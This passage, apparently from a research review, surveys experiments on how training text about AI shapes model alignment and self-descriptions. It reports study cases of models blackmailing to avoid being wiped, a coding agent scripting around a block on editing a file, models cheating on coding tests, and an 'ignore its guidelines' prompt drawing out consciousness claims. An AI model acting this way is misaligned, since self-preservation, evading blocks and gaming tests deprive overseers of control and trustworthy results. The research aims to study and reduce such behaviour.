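Adding alignment documents reduced misaligned choices more than filtering did, and doing both brought little further benefit. When the documents were present throughout training, filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 9% to 4% before post-training, but only from 9% to 7% afterwards. When the documents came after midtraining, the finished model did slightly worse with filtering, making misaligned choices 12% of the time rather than 9%.

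Tice's team thinks the documents work better than filtering because they describe an AI that considers a bad option and rejects it. A model trained on filtered data rarely reads about an AI in that situation, so it may not recognise what is wrong with the tempting choice. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that developers can discourage misalignment without hiding the idea of it from a model.

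However, other text about good AI systems had much less effect. The team rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind and reliable AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a loyal AI companion. These stories were far less effective than the alignment documents in the standard midtraining mix, even though they supplied more tokens (881 million versus 500 million). Another set of 28,872 stories included a virtuous character, often in a supporting role, whose name was a newly invented token. These stories did little for the "AI assistant" persona, but the model scored better than the unfiltered model when the prompt told it that it was that character.

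Much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, while the alignment documents describe an AI's decisions almost from beginning to end. The researchers also acknowledge that the similarity between those documents and the test questions may be the main reason for the difference. Their result therefore supports adding documents about the specific situations that worry a developer, but it does not show that a more cheerful public conversation about AI would have the same effect.

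The comparison is also somewhat unfair to filtering. The team wrote the alignment documents with the test in mind, but filtered with a crude blocklist that removed texts as varied as robot stories and programming guides. A filter that removed only descriptions of AI systems deceiving people or seeking power might do better or worse, but the experiment did not test one.

### Personality and general ability

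The researchers also gave the base models about 8,000 personality questions from a test called TRAIT. In one, a person asks whether it is all right to destroy someone's business in revenge, and the answers range from talking the problem over to hacking the business. The alignment documents lowered the scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They hardly changed broad traits such as openness and extraversion, which suggests a fairly narrow effect. Post-training removed most of the differences in the negative traits.

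The filtered model did worse than the unfiltered one on the negative traits, with scores closer to chance. The researchers attribute this to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. That could explain the personality result, but it would not by itself explain the two-option questions, where filtering had moved the scores away from chance and toward more aligned choices.

The documents also modestly reduced general ability. Averaged over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities, the finished unfiltered model scored 49% and the alignment model 45%. The largest losses were on easy science questions (from 85% to 74%) and physical common sense (from 66% to 55%). The misalignment model also lost 3 points on average, so the good behaviour in the documents probably did not cause the decline. Adding the alignment documents only in midtraining or afterwards lowered the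 average by about 2 points.

### One training run for each condition

Each full training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time and cost roughly $35,000, so the team could afford only one for each condition. The paper's error margins reflect variation across the eight versions of each question, not how much the scores would vary if someone trained the same model again with a different random starting point.

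The largest effects are unlikely to be accidents of training. The researchers trained six base models with alignment documents, three on filtered text and three on unfiltered, and all six scored between 1% and 9% on the article questions. Some of these models share the same pretraining, so they aren't independent repeats. The small rise from 45% to 51% could more easily be an accident, and so could the odd path of the misalignment model. The effect of filtering is larger, but for models trained without added documents, the evidence comes from a single pair.

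The team has withdrawn one result. The researchers had reported in the early draft that a little further training on coding and multiple-choice questions returned some of the models to the misalignment rates they had before post-training. The pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more data, and they concluded that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". Models kept roughly the scores they had at the end of post-training, even after 728 million tokens of such material.

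The format also limits the conclusions. Choosing between A and B is closer to self-description than to action, because the model only has to indicate what an AI would do. These models were too small for realistic tasks with tools, long documents and several steps. The experiment therefore shows only that text about AI can change which option a small model chooses for an AI in a two-option question. Nobody asked the models to argue about the dangers of AI, so the text's effect on their reasoning about risk remains unmeasured. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* took up the separate question of how such text affects larger systems.

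### A difference of message, not of quality

The experiment varied what the documents said about AI, while their quality stayed about the same. The same language models wrote both sets, in the same forms and under the same instructions. For example, the researchers published the openings of two textbook chapters on the question about designing a successor, one from each set. Both begin with an abstract, describe the two courses of action and introduce an explanation of why the AI preferred one of them. A scorer who looked only at whether a text gives reasons would probably rate the two about equally.

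The misalignment documents include careful writing about risk, such as a chapter that presents an AI hiding its abilities as a warning and discusses safeguards. The late-stage results therefore fit Turner's view that a responsible description of misaligned AI could still encourage misalignment, though the researchers did not test the cautionary documents separately from the rest.

The other comparisons don't isolate the effect of argument quality. The blocklist removed both careful essays and angry comments, and the rewritten novels differed from the alignment documents in subject and form as well as in how much reasoning they contained. None of the synthetic documents is much like a forum debate, where people answer one another and sometimes change their minds.

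An experiment that varied only the quality of the argument and kept its message fixed could be fairly cheap at this scale. Tice's team has released its models and documents, and paid about $500 for a billion tokens of synthetic text. The extra stage after midtraining used about 0.2% as many tokens as a full training run, so the processor time for each new version might cost around $100.

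## Does the effect last in larger models and after further training?

Tice's team tested small models on two-option questions. Commercial assistants are much larger and go through long reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks, which could erase what they learned earlier from text about AI. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tested models closer to their own products. OpenAI found little lasting effect, while Anthropic found a large one.

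### The argument that post-training matters more

Critics of *AI 2027* said that publishing such a scenario could help bring it about. In reply, the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values and that post-training matters much more.

Their main evidence is how current assistants behave. Claude mostly acts like the helpful assistant that its post-training rewards, rather than like the Terminator. It also seems to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most people who write on the internet care less about. Even its faults, such as flattering users, usually come from what post-training rewarded.

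The writers expect post-training to matter even more as developers use more computing power for it, though they admit they have no proof that a stage's share of the computing determines how much it shapes a model's values. They also think reinforcement learning on hard problems creates its own dangers, and cite a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited a file it had instructions to leave alone. When the company blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to change the file, then tried to persuade users to change it. An agent could learn that kind of persistence from being rewarded for finishing tasks, without reading any stories about rebellious machines.

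The group also discusses Anthropic's earlier experiment with documents about reward hacking. Claude cheated more after training on documents that said it constantly cheats, but the tendency dropped sharply after every kind of post-training that dealt with the model's behaviour rather than the format of its answers.

The writers say anything they publish is a tiny fraction of training text. That is a good reason for one author not to worry, but it doesn't apply to the debate as a whole.

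The weak point in their case is that an assistant's ordinary conduct is little evidence of what it would do in a situation its post-training never covered. A reader raised this objection in a comment on the post and suggested that a model then falls back on characters from pretraining. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* is the obvious example. It put models in invented situations where causing harm was the only way to achieve their goals, and Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials. The models generally preferred ethical options when they had any, so the figure does not describe everyday use.

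### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI published the first test of Tice's documents on a larger model. The researchers started with a model that had finished standard pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, or about 340 million tokens. A second copy got the same amount of text about badly behaved AI, and a third got neither.

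All three models then had the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or amplified the documents' effect. After post-training, the models did about equally well on tests of science and programming.

On Tice's own two-option questions, the model trained on good examples chose the aligned action most often and the one trained on bad examples least often, as expected. Compared with Tice's results, the gaps were smaller and all three models chose the aligned action much more often. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are less like the documents.

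The order did not hold on less similar tests. The researchers ran seven tests in a chat format, including one in which the model continued real ChatGPT conversations likely to draw out deception and one with questions about the model's goals. On five, the model trained on good examples scored about the same as the one trained on bad examples. It did better on a blackmail test and worse on a set of difficult trade-offs involving human well-being.

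The agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task, didn't show consistent differences between the models either. Some tested for secret rule-breaking, and others used coding problems that were impossible to solve without cheating. The model trained on good examples did best on the tests for falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, but worst on a task that involved checking long documents. The three averages did not differ significantly.

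More surprisingly, both sets of documents seemed to help in the chat tests. The two models trained on them did at least as well as the third model on every test, and much better on two. OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents made alignment more salient. If so, a model trained on many accounts of an AI deciding whether to deceive someone would recognise such situations more readily, whatever the AI chose, and might then learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. This could also help explain Tice's odd result, in which the model given text about bad AI throughout training ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one.

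If salience is the explanation, gloomy and cheerful writing about AI would have much the same effect on behaviour, and the message would matter less than Turner proposed. But the experiment can't establish this. The third model read nothing in place of the documents, so some of the benefit might have come from training on 340 million extra tokens of any kind. A fourth model trained on unrelated documents, such as texts about railway engineering, would have tested that. The researchers also note that the documents may have taught the models to recognise when they are being tested. As with Tice's models, each condition had only one training run.

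### Anthropic's stories and constitution

Two months later, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported a larger and more durable effect in work meant to stop the blackmail. In one test scenario, a model with the goal of serving American interests reads a company's email and learns that the company is about to wipe it and that Kyle, an employee who could halt the wipe, is having an affair. The model can accept being wiped or threaten to expose the affair.

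In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often under its own name, and considerably more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This gave the team some evidence that the Claude 4 models were falling back on expectations from pretraining where their safety training had left a gap. Post-training had apparently attached good behaviour more firmly to the Claude character than to AI systems in general.

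To change those wider expectations, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended values. They did not ask for stories about blackmail or anything else in the tests. They then gave the model some general chat training and compared it with one that had not been trained on the stories. The stories significantly reduced misaligned behaviour.

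A much larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the rate kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories of an AI handling difficult conversations calmly also helped, although many of the conversations were quite ordinary. Kutasov's team doesn't know whether the calmness mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

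The instructions for writing the documents called for a range of tones and some criticism of the constitution. A second copy of Claude then rewrote each draft. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web pages, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution.

To test whether the gains lasted, the researchers put four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better behaved stayed better behaved than the others throughout.

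Salience could explain part of these results too, because the comparison model was given no documents at all. A second comparison model, trained on stories about badly behaved AI, would have helped to test this. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but these scores don't settle the question either. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on similar scenarios, and it changed several parts of the training of later models at once.

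### Did fiction cause the blackmail?

Anthropic said in a post on X that it believes "the original source" of Claude's blackmail attempts was internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation (Leistner, 2026, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*). In a more technical account, Kutasov says only that the models "most likely" learned their expectations from science fiction.

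The researchers inferred this explanation without tracing the blackmail to any particular text. They showed that safety training had a gap, that the AI's name mattered, and that stories about a principled AI helped. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it, since such stories might also help a model that had learned blackmail from thrillers about people.

The model might also have derived the idea from the goal it had been given. Kutasov's team published a sample of reasoning in which a model writes that its main directive is to serve American interests, that being shut down would stop it from doing so, and that it therefore needs to act. The sample mentions no fictional villain, but a model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to where its behaviour came from.

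A direct test would be to pretrain two models on data that differed only in whether it included stories about hostile AI, then run the blackmail scenario on both. Tice's filtered and unfiltered models come closest to this, but the blocklist removed far more than fiction, and the models were too small for a realistic test.

### Why the two companies' results differ

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
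| Models | About the size of o4-mini | Claude Haiku and Sonnet models |
| Documents | Various AI systems facing a choice | Claude's constitution, and stories about well-behaved AI |
| Amount | About 340 million tokens | 14 million to 350 million tokens |
| Later training | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | General chat, followed in one experiment by reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
| Main tests | Seven chat tests and two groups of agentic tests | Blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime |

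The amount of text probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Anthropic saw a benefit with far less than OpenAI used. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. OpenAI also found that the model trained on good examples did best on a blackmail test slightly adapted from Anthropic's. Anthropic concentrated on situations in which its models had already behaved badly, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

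The documents also differed. Many of Anthropic's described Claude by name and gave it a full set of values, while Tice's described invented systems such as Lumen, each making a single decision. A model therefore had more reason to treat Tice's documents as information about other systems.

What later training rewards may matter most. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems and did not specifically reinforce what the model had learned about good conduct. Other teams have since tested some of these possibilities.

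### Later attempts on other models

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a partial replication on Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. The researchers wrote documents, such as imitation Reddit threads, that described a Gemini with good character traits, and example chats in which the assistant showed those traits. The chats improved results on all four safety tests, and the documents improved results on most of them. The two methods often worked better together.

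DeepMind's team spent many weeks on the documents without a positive result, and early versions badly damaged the model's general abilities. The models also learned to list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. DeepMind's results support Anthropic's claim that documents can improve a commercial model, but they also suggest that post-training is more dependable. OpenAI separately found that reinforcement learning for beneficial behaviour in one subject area improved alignment in unrelated areas.

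Model size doesn't have a simple effect. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents to teach models that unsafe behaviour belonged only in a specially marked context. In a model with 120 billion parameters, this limited how far bad behaviour spread from later training, but the result did not replicate reliably in related models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. They think the method is sensitive to the details of training.

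Even ordinary further training can remove an effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. This model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on compassionate questions and answers. After 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, both models scored about 52%.

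Tice's team had found that the effects of its documents survived post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training could explain the conflicting results, because they trained a model on the documents after post-training, whereas Tice's team started with base models. If so, Brazilek and Tidmarsh's result is weaker evidence about the effects of pretraining text.

### A few examples against millions of words

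In the most systematic later study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can either follow a charter that shares the work fairly or choose the cheapest crews. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about AI dispatchers that followed one principle or the other.

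They then gave each model 8,192 examples of the task in which both principles led to the same choice, so the examples taught the task without showing which principle was behind the choice. When the principles later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if its documents had described charter-followers.

Next, the researchers changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the correct choice was clearly the cheaper crew. The rate at which the model followed the charter fell to 13%, even though it had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents in favour of the charter. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so its self-description no longer matched its behaviour.

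The persona selection model suggests why so few examples could have such a large effect. Only an example that fits one principle better than the other shifts the odds between them, and the shifts multiply. Suppose the documents make the charter nine times as probable as the profit motive, and each of the 164 changed examples is a mere 5% more likely under the profit motive. Then

1.05¹⁶⁴ ≈ 3,000, and 3,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 330.

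The profit motive would end up about 330 times as probable as the charter. The real model still followed the charter 13% of the time, so it did not update this sharply. But the calculation shows how a little clear evidence in post-training can outweigh a lot of earlier training text.

The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrating the desired behaviour. The researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the later demonstrations. Charter documents raised the largest model's compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%, while its compliance with the demonstrated clauses was near-perfect. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples in the documents with general descriptions of the same clauses.

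Most public argument about AI is closer to the general descriptions. But the voyages are an artificial task, and a commercial developer may have better methods than the public ones Baines's team used.

### Training that rewards the opposite

Reinforcement learning can also reward behavior that the documents discourage. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a constitution, using documents, examples and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems.

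The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with a constitution reached 60% in the same time and had caught up by step 120. In these models, 92% of harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34%.

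Some of the good behaviour survived in other settings. After a different course of training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original on short written tasks. Khursheed and his co-authors suggest that the effect may have persisted in Anthropic's experiment because reinforcement learning there never rewarded the opposite of what the documents taught. Kutasov's team had similarly said that its methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if the model's training encouraged cheating.

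*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that training on documents can even backfire. Models that learn to cheat on coding problems often become misaligned in other ways, perhaps because they associate cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny tried to break that association by training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates.

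The model that had read the documents then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and it became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without reading them. Across repeated runs, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Putting the same idea in the instructions during reinforcement learning did prevent the wider misalignment.

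The documents worked better when they created a new association. Jose and Stastny used another set to link cheating with particular ethical positions, and models that later learned to cheat adopted those positions. If this pattern holds more widely, developers may find it easier to teach a model something new about AI than to replace what it learned from the public debate. Anthropic's stories did reduce blackmail, though, so training can still change old expectations.

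### Do reasons make the lesson last?

Anthropic's most relevant result on the quality of argument comes from training on example conversations, not documents. Kutasov's team first tried to correct Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining a tempting unethical option. Although the examples closely resembled the tests, the average rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

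The researchers then had the model write new responses to the same kind of situation, with extra instructions that they removed before training. They got the best results by instructing it to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The assistant still turned down the unethical option, but it discussed its ethical obligations at more length. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%. The pattern was similar when every training set had the same number of examples.

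Another training set contained conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. For example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant explains why people should make that decision and helps the engineer think it through. Training on just 3 million tokens of this advice cut misaligned behaviour to about 1%, the same reduction as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. The model also did better in a broader safety assessment.

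The researchers left out one step at a time to find out which mattered. Without the step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without the last step, in which Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it, the rate was 19%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depended on that last step.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, which is plausible, but neither comparison changes only the reasoning. The extra instructions supplied values, such as opposition to deception, and the final revision brought the answers closer to the constitution. The improved examples therefore had fuller arguments but also a somewhat different message.

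Other evidence is mixed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about a model's intended values can change what it later learns from the same examples. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also reports that training on the reason for a behaviour improved generalization in very simple models.

But Khursheed's team found little difference between three models whose constitutions had the same rules. One constitution gave no reasons for the rules, one said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived them from loyalty to America. Under the third, for example, the model was supposed to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. All three models gave in to the harmful training at about the same rate and made similar excuses.

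This counts against the idea that any reason will do, though the researchers trained only one model on each constitution. It is weaker evidence against Kutasov's result, because Khursheed's team varied the motive attached to a rule, while the advice conversations showed how to apply rules in hard cases.

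## Where do a model's statements about itself come from?

The voyage experiment showed that a model's self-description need not match its behaviour. The wording and content of a self-description may also have different sources. A model can learn the stock phrase "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings" without learning anything about how it will behave. Two studies from September 2026 help to separate wording from content. One traced the stock phrases to the stage of training that introduces them, and the other tested whether models' predictions of their own behaviour are really about themselves.

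### Searching the training text for a phrase

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) examined two families of open models with public checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a corpus that predates the spread of chatbot transcripts on the web. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, was trained on newer text that includes such transcripts.

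Šekrst tested 66 pretraining checkpoints, taken from one small model in each family, and OLMo 2 at three points in its post-training. The test used a fixed set of 40 items, including eight chat requests that only the post-trained versions received. The models wrote about 90,000 continuations in total.

Šekrst also counted phrases in four datasets: the Pile (383 billion tokens), Dolma (2.6 trillion), OLMo 2's post-training example dialogues (about 0.65 billion) and its preference data, which consists of better and worse replies (about 0.53 billion). The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

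| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The first phrase never occurs in the Pile. It occurs 742 times in Dolma and 1,737 times in the example dialogues, although Dolma is about 4,000 times larger. The preference counts include both the better and the worse replies, so they show that the phrase is common there, not that training favoured it. This version of Dolma also only approximates OLMo 2's actual pretraining data.

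OLMo 2 did not pick up the language of denial from the chatbot transcripts in its pretraining data, although Šekrst had expected it to. One test item gives the model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compares the probabilities of six possible next words. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, "access" had 96% of the probability and "feelings" had 0.1%. The model was following ordinary English usage. In the Dolma corpus, "I don't have access" is about 34 times as common as "I don't have feelings". After training on the example dialogues, "feelings" rose to 25% and "access" fell to 24%.

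The difference in rates is enormous, but the difference in the number of exposures is not. If OLMo 2's pretraining data contained the phrase "as an AI language model" at Dolma's rate, then

4,000 billion tokens × 0.28 per billion ≈ 1,100 occurrences,

compared with 1,737 in one pass through the example dialogues. The number of times the model read the phrase therefore can't explain much of the change. The dialogues put it in the assistant's own replies, at high concentration and late in training, and any of these could matter. Tice's team also found that documents about misaligned AI had a larger effect when a model read them late.

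### What each stage of post-training changes

Other test items used ten questions, mostly about the models' inner lives, such as whether they were conscious or afraid of being shut down. Each question appeared in five settings, including as a plain question and in a story in which someone asks a chatbot. The first row of the table below covers all five settings, and the other two rows cover only the plain questions.

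| | Base model | After example dialogues | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks as an AI | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Answers yes | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Answers no | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |

The example dialogues taught the model to speak as an AI. Preference training then halved how often it answered yes but hardly changed how often it spoke as an AI. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made little further difference here. A program sorted the answers by searching for words such as "yes" and "no", so the base model's figures are rough.

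The base model had learned from pretraining how an AI character might talk, but it did not speak as that character by default. Across its checkpoints, 74% of the passages in which it spoke as an AI came from the story setting.

A much broader survey also found that post-training changes self-descriptions. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. They could compare a base model with its post-trained version in 67 cases. Agreement with statements about warmth, absorption and meaning rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

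Agreement with statements about distress, personal flaws and risky ambitions showed no such uniform shift. It changed by only 0.04 on average, rising in some developers' models and falling in others. Among post-trained models, but not base models, the larger ones tended to agree with these statements less. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that developers set stricter limits on what their most capable models may say about themselves.

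### One model, several accounts of itself

The finished OLMo 2 model described itself inconsistently. When Šekrst asked it plainly whether it was conscious, it answered no 23 times out of 25. It answered yes 9 times when asked for a one-word answer, and 19 times when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. After training on the example dialogues alone, it had answered yes to that last request only 3 times out of 25, so the later stages of training suppressed the claim in one setting and made it easier to draw out in another. When asked to write a diary entry "as yourself", the model described a human day 24 times out of 25, with details such as birdsong in the morning or a jog through a park.

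The format of the conversation had a larger effect than most changes of wording. Assistants normally receive a conversation in a chat template, a layout with special markers that show whose turn it is. When Šekrst gave the finished model the same questions as plain text, the share of continuations in which it spoke as an AI fell from 34% to 5%. The share of yes answers to the plain questions rose from 8% to 32%, close to the base model's 30%.

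Post-training had still changed the model itself, since the probability of "feelings" rose across the stages even when Šekrst measured it without the template. The template seems to trigger behavior that post-training has tied to the assistant's turn. Some of the drop may also come from giving a chat model text in an unfamiliar format.

This complicates the survey by Plisiecki and colleagues, who gave base models plain text and post-trained models their chat templates. As they acknowledge, their comparison of base models with their post-trained versions therefore cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of format. The relationship with size among post-trained models does not depend on that comparison.

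Šekrst concludes that a model's denial of consciousness, if training produced it, is no better as evidence than a claim to be conscious that training produced. A self-report would become evidence about an internal state if researchers could identify the state independently, change it while keeping the prompt the same, and see the report change to match. Šekrst cites an experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic that partly meets this standard. Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model, and under favourable conditions Claude Opus models reported it about 20% of the time. Some statements by models may therefore depend on what is happening inside them, but the experiment does not show whether models can describe their general character.

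### Can models predict their own behaviour?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models' self-descriptions by treating them as predictions. They used nine evaluations, covering behaviour such as lying under pressure, discrimination and cheating for points. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, and counted each frontier model twice, with and without extra reasoning, for a total of twelve.

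In one evaluation, a model answers multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and a user then insists that a different answer is correct. The researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each subject, asked it to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the behaviour, and 0 means that they don't track it at all. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in. It scored zero because making the same prediction for every subject can't identify the ones in which it gives in most.

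These are the average correlations across models and evaluations:

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation; question about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation; question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Exact test items; question about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test items; question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
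| Exact test items; average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Measured behaviour of other models; no question asked | 0.53 |

A model's self-report was almost useless when the model had only a description to go on. Self-reports improved when it saw the exact items, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" then worked about as well as asking about the model itself. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is well within the margin of error.

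Averaging several answers cancels out some of their individual mistakes, so the figure of 0.35 does not mean that any one model knew another better than it knew itself. In a fairer comparison, each model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models, so there is very little sign of self-knowledge.

The models predicted their own behaviour poorly even where they differed greatly from one another, as they did in how often they broke company policy while working as an airline's booking agent. Low scores would be less surprising for predictions of accuracy on knowledge tests, because the models mostly found the same subjects hard and so each had little distinctive to know about itself.

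Models had no advantage over an outside analyst even when they saw their own records. With their measured results from other parts of an evaluation, the models' predictions reached 0.19, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4 acting as an outside analyst with the same records. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models'.

There is a little evidence on the other side. Predictions made using the exact items contained some information that other models' behaviour did not, mainly about discrimination and giving in to users. This information could be self-knowledge, or general knowledge of AI that this group of models happened not to reflect.

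Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general changed their answers, mostly by making them more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the items. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on the knowledge tests. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it is exploratory.

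An evaluation of whether agents under pressure use a forbidden tool shows how this bias can hide what a model knows. Models consistently denied that they or any other named model would use it. When the questions used the exact test items, the correlation was 0.06 for questions about the model itself and 0.43 for questions about AI agents in general. The models could tell which situations were risky for an AI, but did not apply that knowledge when asked about themselves.

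### The human characters behind the Assistant

If a model's account of itself is mostly a general theory of AI assistants, text about AI is an obvious possible source of that theory. Text about people may matter as well.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instructed three open models to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions as each one. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text, and compared them with the activations when the models answered as themselves:

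assistant axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations as other characters.

Evaluators, consultants and analysts lie near the Assistant's end of this direction, while ghosts, hermits and sea monsters lie near the other end. The researchers could also push a model along the direction by adding or subtracting it while the model wrote. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers pushed it away from the Assistant's end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

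Lu's team tested whether this axis predates post-training by taking it from two post-trained models and applying it to their base versions. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When pushed toward the Assistant end of the axis, they wrote more about supportive and professional work, described themselves more often as friendly or kind, and mentioned religious or spiritual purposes less often. Anthropic lists therapists, consultants and coaches among the human roles linked to the axis before post-training.

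Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. The first part fits the evidence well, but the second is less certain, because people wrote nearly all the sentences on the web that begin "My job is to", so the test was likely to produce human characters.

Related work suggests that models learn some character traits very early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) looked for directions linked to evil, flattery, rudeness and humour in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Directions found within the first 0.22% of pretraining could still shift the finished assistant's behaviour. To find them in base models, the researchers used descriptions of a character called Alex rather than of AI systems. The result fits the persona selection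 model, but it does not show that arguments about AI created these traits.

Lu's team also simulated long conversations on several subjects and found that models stayed close to the Assistant persona during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it when the simulated user pressed them about AI consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged the user's belief that they were awakening a new kind of mind. In long philosophical discussions, a model's account of its own nature may therefore depend less on the trained Assistant, and more on other characters from pretraining, than it does in a short answer to a direct question.

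### What public argument could contribute

These results suggest that most of the wording of a model's self-descriptions comes from post-training, while their content resembles a general theory of AI assistants. The phrase "As an AI language model" is unlikely to come from a forum thread, but a thread could help teach a model that AI systems cheat under pressure or refuse to be switched off. The model might then draw on that when someone asks what it would do.

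Blandfort and Pawar suggest something similar, that models learned their shared picture of AI from text about AI assistants. But they did not vary the training text or trace any prediction to a document, so this is only a possible explanation. Post-training could also supply part of the picture, since its example dialogues show an assistant at work. Some of the predictions may not require a picture of AI, because a model can predict that other models will do badly in a subject from how hard the questions look.

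Šekrst's counts don't settle the question either. They cover fixed phrases, but people can word the argument that an AI would deceive its developers in many ways. The counts also don't distinguish argument from news, fiction or transcripts. Neither study examined the quality of the arguments or showed that public debate shaped what models say about themselves.

If public argument does contribute, it probably influences beliefs about AI in general the most. The flattering shift would then make its effect hard to see in ordinary self-reports, because a model could absorb a bleak view of AI from the debate and still say that it would never misbehave. Questions about "capable AI agents in general" would detect such a view better.

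### Tracing a larger open model

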